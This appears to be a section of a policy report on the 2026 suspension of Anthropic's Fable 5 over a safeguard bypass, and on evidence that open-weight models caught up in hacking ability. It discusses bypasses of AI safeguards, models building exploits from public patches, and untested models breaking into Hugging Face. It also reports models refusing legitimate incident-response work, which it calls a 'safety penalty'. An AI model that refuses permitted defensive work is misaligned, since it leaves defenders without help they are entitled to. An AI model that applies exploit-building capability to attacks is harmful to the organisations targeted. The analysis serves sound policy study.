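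In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the directive gave no details of the security concern. It said the demonstration it had seen revealed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic argued that if such a narrow finding justified recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people, developers would have to stop releasing new models. It did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted Congress to define that power and the process to be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

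Anthropic's later tests support its narrower point. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but Katie Moussouris, to whom it had shown Amazon's report, also told Axios that the response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. The tests covered only what Amazon's researchers had obtained, and an attacker with more time might have obtained more.

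The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026). It also promised government evaluators earlier access to new models and their safeguards. A new classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming work.

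Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of bypasses. The proposed scale covers how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still takes, and how easily other people could get hold of the technique. On Anthropic's evidence, the June bypass would score low on the first of these. An agreed scale might have let the two sides debate the bypass's severity that Friday, which would have been more useful than arguing about whether Anthropic was taking the matter seriously.

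The order may have brought better safeguards and more government testing sooner than Anthropic would otherwise have provided them. No public evidence shows that it prevented an attack. The order also alarmed allies. Nolan quotes Al Carns, a British member of parliament, as saying that hospitals in Britain had been using Fable 5 when it disappeared. He also quotes the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe as warning that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Governments that share this concern have a reason to prefer open-weight models, which an American order cannot switch off, although developers cannot monitor their use.

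### The open letter

On 14 June Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, and dozens of colleagues wrote an open letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. The letter had 54 signatures when Poireault covered it in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (2026) and nearly 150 when Axios published *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories included Moussouris, who took part in the Wassenaar talks, and executives at Zoom, Adobe and the security company Sophos.

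The signatories wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into exploits, but "not uniquely good". That was a fair description of Fable 5 as released to the public, at least for the findings in Amazon's report. It is much less convincing for Mythos 5, which the order also covered. Stamos conceded in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous chain of attacks.

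They also warned that Chinese models were "only months behind the best American models", as Ortutay reported, and that China's government probably had better ones in private. Kimi K2.7's success in Anthropic's tests is consistent with the first claim, although the tasks were easy enough for Haiku. The claim about private models is a guess. Restriction could still be useful if the American lead is only months, because staged access is meant to gain a few months, but a short lead limits how long the benefits of any restriction can outweigh its drawbacks.

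The signatories' main complaint was that the order had taken the best models away from defenders while adversaries were advancing. Attackers could turn to other models, but so could most defenders, and Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout. SC Media reported that Zack Korman, a founder of the AI security company Embroidery, said the letter contradicted itself and that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway. According to Axios, the signatories themselves wrote that Fable's strict safeguards had become a "source of humor in the cyber community" on the day it launched. If the models were not uniquely good, and the public one refused much security work, then losing them for less than three weeks did most defenders little harm. Glasswing partners who were searching critical software with Mythos 5 had more to lose, but nobody has published a measure of the damage.

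The request for an "open, scientific and transparent process" of risk assessment is the best supported part of the letter. Outsiders could not check the government's reasoning, and Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence. Some secrecy is sensible, since publishing a working bypass would help attackers. Officials could still have shared the evidence with Anthropic in writing and published the standard they applied.

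The signatories did not oppose regulation in general, but they wanted rules based on scientific evidence and a democratic process, with restrictions only as far as public safety requires. That is close to Anthropic's position, and it would allow staged access. Stamos was more worried about precedent. He told Axios that the government had in effect decided American models "can't do defensive security research". His fear looked exaggerated after the controls were lifted, but the settlement partly supported it, because the new classifier blocks work that Anthropic itself had described as routine and defensive.

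### What safeguards cost defenders

Safeguards can hinder defenders even when no government is involved. In *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's threat research group Talos, Bianco (2026) uses the title phrase for the time that security teams lose when a model refuses legitimate work, such as explaining how a piece of malware operates. The analyst then has to do the work by hand, perhaps while an intruder is still in the network. Attackers who use open-weight models avoid this delay.

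Some of these refusals are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past the block still can't get anything dangerous. It made this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wide margin protects better against misuse, but defenders bear much of the inconvenience.

Bianco's main example is the July intrusion at Hugging Face. Anthropic's Opus and Fable refused much of the investigators' work, according to Fortune (2026), and the investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from Z.ai. Another benefit of the switch, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), was that the attacker's data and the passwords it contained never left the company. Bianco thinks the change of model delayed the response, though Hugging Face still finished in hours. One incident can't show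 how common such refusals are, and Bianco sensibly advises security teams to measure their own models' refusal rates and keep a fallback ready.

Vetted access could solve much of this problem. Anthropic's Defense Access covers incident response and malware analysis, the kind of work Hugging Face needed. But a team has to enrol before an intrusion, because even a two-day decision is slow when an intruder is copying its files. It also has to have a paid plan, verify its identity and attest that it has certain security controls, and it may still get some refusals. A clinic with no security staff is unlikely to have done any of this.

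Such a clinic might do better with a product that doesn't let users instruct the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security tools that run Mythos 5 in the background and return only a particular result, such as a suggested patch or an alert. Customers can't ask the model for an exploit. Some risk remains because a suggested patch reveals where the flaw is, and anyone can submit copied open-source code as their own.

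The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, raises a different objection, that limits on public release miss risky uses inside companies and governments. In the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, the models that broke in included one that OpenAI had not released, and OpenAI had removed their safeguards for testing. Neither vetting customers nor delaying release longer would have stopped them. Preventing that kind of accident requires rules for how developers test and contain their models before anyone outside the company can use them.

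## What the evidence of 2026 says about the points in dispute

Events between April and December 2026 provide some evidence on how long attackers had to wait for a model like Mythos Preview, how much defenders repaired in that time, and what attackers did afterwards.

### How much time restriction buys

The head start ends when somebody releases an open-weight model that is about as good at hacking. In summer 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how long this usually takes. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with older closed models, and counts the months between the releases of models that performed about equally.

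The institute first gave the models 70 short tasks in areas such as attacking websites, breaking encryption and working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Some tasks needed only a technical background, while the hardest needed at least ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

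AISI also used *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far on it as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. V4-Pro did worse on this range than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had never been the best at hacking, so its lag there was longer than the headline figure. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has few of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be somewhat shorter.

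*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used different tests and also found that model's hacking ability level with Opus 4.6. But GLM-5.2 was still far behind Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had reserved for Project Glasswing. In ExploitBench, a model receives a vulnerable version of Chrome's JavaScript engine and the patch for it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Mythos Preview earned 57% of the available points and GLM-5.2 earned 21%. AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview had made.

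Z.ai's GLM-5.3 soon came close. The company announced the model on 14 August and had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company then released them under the permissive MIT licence.

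GLM-5.3 was announced 129 days after Mythos Preview, which was announced on 7 April, and the two-week delay brings the gap to 143 days. If the two models are equivalent, Glasswing's first partners had a head start of less than five months, and the organisations that joined on 2 June had less than three.

### Whether GLM-5.3 is equivalent to Mythos Preview

Anthropic's researchers treat the two models as comparable. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with similar abilities "have now arrived." They found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own and that its safeguards were weak. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if officials see open-weight rivals as dangerous, but on 17 September CAISI had already rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

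The evidence on longer attacks is less clear. The security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's ranges. The tests differ, so the results can't be compared directly, but GLM-5.3 seems closer to Mythos Preview at writing exploits than at completing an intrusion.

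A third measure, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit-building, into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 is level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

The six to seven months are more plausibly counted back from 23 October, when Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, restated the finding as a comparison between "today's" best open model and the closed models of six to seven months ago. That reaches back to the weeks around Mythos Preview's announcement. Counting back from GLM-5.3's announcement would give January or February, well before Mythos Preview, but in June GLM-5.2 had already matched a February model, and GLM-5.3 was better. Counting from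 October also explains why Epoch's figure is longer than 143 days, because a lag measured on a particular day keeps growing until the next strong open model appears.

The lag may have shrunk again since then. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier. That comparison covers general ability, though, and a model can be closer to the frontier in some skills than in others.

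A reasonable estimate is that staged access gave defenders four to seven extra months in 2026. Most health-care organisations install patches so slowly that they would still have been exposed when GLM-5.3's weights came out, even if every patch had been ready in April.

### Whether repair keeps pace with discovery

The patches were not ready in April. On 22 May Anthropic reported that in Glasswing's first weeks about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, the top two grades. Cloudflare, whose network carries a large share of web traffic, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6.

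Anthropic did not say how many of the partners' 10,000 were patched, but it published figures for a separate project in which it scanned more than 1,000 open-source programs with Mythos Preview.

| Anthropic's open-source scan, 22 May 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate of high or critical flaws | 6,202 |
| Of these, flaws that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
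| Real flaws that the checkers also graded high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

Nine in ten of the checked findings were real, so false alarms were a small part of the problem. The model also overstated severity, and checkers confirmed its ratings in only 62% of cases. Most of the delay came after discovery, because someone had to reproduce each flaw, reassess its severity, check for an existing fix and write a detailed report. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Some maintainers, already swamped with poor AI-written bug reports, asked Anthropic to slow down.

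Only 14% of reported flaws had been patched, but this figure makes progress on repairs look worse than it was. Many reports were only weeks old, and maintainers customarily get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic also thought it had missed some patches that maintainers made without announcing them. The two-week average repair time it gave probably makes repairs look faster than they were, because it excludes flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

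Companies that repaired their own code were much faster, since they didn't have to persuade a volunteer to read a report. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities using Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. This supports one point made by advocates of defensive AI, that many organisations could make progress without a restricted model. For open-source software, paying people to check reports and review patches would probably do more than another round of scanning.

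The number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities rose sharply after Mythos Preview appeared, according to the July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). More disclosures can mean that more flaws are getting fixed, but each one adds work for the administrators who have to install the updates.

### What a published fix gives away

Fixing a vulnerability can also expose users to attack, because open-source developers usually publish the fix before they send users the update. This patch gap mattered less when turning a fix into an exploit took expertise and time.

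*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports a test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. The researchers gave it up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. The model produced a working attack on each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 in computing each. Preparation and earlier experiments had cost more than $100,000. The researchers spent a similar sum on Chrome without success.

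The study imitated an unskilled attacker with limited resources, but few such attackers have $100,000 to spend on preparation. However, a criminal group that paid for the set-up could reuse it, and later attacks would be cheap. The attacks on the newest versions also depended on a second flaw that was not yet public. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it, so the next attempt should be harder.

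The study makes no claim about whether open-weight models favour offence or defence overall, which is sensible because it measured only the attacker's side. Still, the result weakens the assumption that a flaw stops being dangerous once a maintainer has patched it. Browsers install updates automatically and have one of the shorter patch gaps in the industry. If a model can turn a public fix into an exploit within two days, an organisation that takes a year to install updates gives attackers far more time than they need.

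### Whether attackers have gained

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, argued in early autumn that fears about open-weight models looked exaggerated. GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview, its weights had been public for more than a month, and there was little public evidence of much change. Lambert concluded that even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought there would have been more incidents, but that they would have reflected an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk.

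A month was a short time to judge by. The comparison also leaves out the months between April and August, when Glasswing's partners and many others were searching their software for vulnerabilities and releasing patches. Attackers who downloaded GLM-5.3 therefore faced better-prepared targets than attackers with Mythos Preview would have faced in April. A quiet September was consistent with both Lambert's view and the view that the head start had worked.

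On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word had leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days later, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers but no mass exploitation. Although the episode was disruptive, defenders had found the flaws first and, as far as anyone could tell by then, had repaired enough sites in time.

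Lambert returned to the subject on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He cited the PHP flaws, a critical vulnerability in the programming platform GitLab and the month's nickname, "Black October". He largely stood by his earlier argument but was "nervous about it", and he was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for a forced and expensive change in how the industry handles software. He also pointed out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. Someone with the Firefox exploit would still need to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it.

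Evidence from later in the autumn suggests that attackers have gained. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but were not a new kind of attack, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

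Such attempts can be cheap. One run on AISI's test range cost about $85 with either Opus model at advertised prices, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far as the others, but someone who attacks thousands of poorly protected organisations may not need the best model.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose from fewer than seven to about 52. Observers suspect AI was involved in many of these cases, but the total does not show how many. A single flaw in a popular product can also produce hundreds of reports at once, so 16 days of reports are weak evidence of a lasting eightfold increase.

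According to Newsweek, the FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. The warning does not show how many of the targets were breached.

Together these reports make Lambert's original "fine" hard to defend, though the harm they describe falls well short of the "actual disaster" that the podcaster Rob Wiblin predicted in April if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos Preview. The reports also somewhat weaken the position of Saxe, who in July saw no sign of a wholesale change in attackers' methods. The methods may be the same, but attackers can now use them more often and at lower cost. The British report strengthens the case for Saxe's advice to fix ordinary weaknesses, since most of the attacks it describes exploited them.

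How much of the rise is due to open-weight models remains uncertain. The timing is consistent with a link, since the rise began within weeks of GLM-5.3's release, but attackers were already using open-source agents before then. In August, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found such agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The resale of access also shows that people can get around restrictions on closed models, though developers can at least look for resold accounts and close them.

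### What the incidents led to

Repairs came first. PHP issued an emergency release, and Mozilla then fixed the extra flaw from the Epoch study in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly. Ament and colleagues doubt that this is fast enough and want developers to keep security fixes private until they can ship them. That would shorten the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users, but it would be awkward for open-source projects, where outside volunteers check changes in public. The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to intrusions were under strain. Lambert took this as a sign that the system was working, but that view will be harder to support if the strain continues.

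Developers also widened defenders' access to AI. In October, Anthropic introduced new levels of vetted access and security products that run Mythos 5. Like Glasswing, OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives defenders early use of the company's strongest models. In August, Z.ai offered open-source maintainers scans of their code by a GLM model. It claimed that its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, including over 1,000 of critical or high severity. It hasn't shown how many of the flaws have been patched.

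Proposals to limit open-weight models go back to the summer. Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open models with hacking skills at or near the state of the art. OpenAI sells access to closed models, so it would gain from limits on open ones. Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering regulating open models. The White House's voluntary review scheme did not yet cover such models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

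The Next Web also describes the disagreement over whether to publish such models at all. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system which stops one attack can help stop millions more. His company's own investigators needed GLM-5.2 in July. Papadatos calls Delangue's argument overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He argues that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

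The slow pace of repair supports Papadatos's argument about hospitals, but an American limit would have done little about GLM-5.3 because its developer, Z.ai, is based in Beijing. Nobody can recall the weights Z.ai has released. An American rule could stop American companies from releasing similar models, but it could also discourage them from using Chinese ones. Investigators like Hugging Face's would then lose a tool that attackers kept using. Governments would need the cooperation of the developer or the Chinese authorities to delay the next model of this kind. Z.ai showed some willingness to delay a release when it voluntarily held GLM-5.3 back for two weeks, but most maintainers need longer than that to get a patch to their users.
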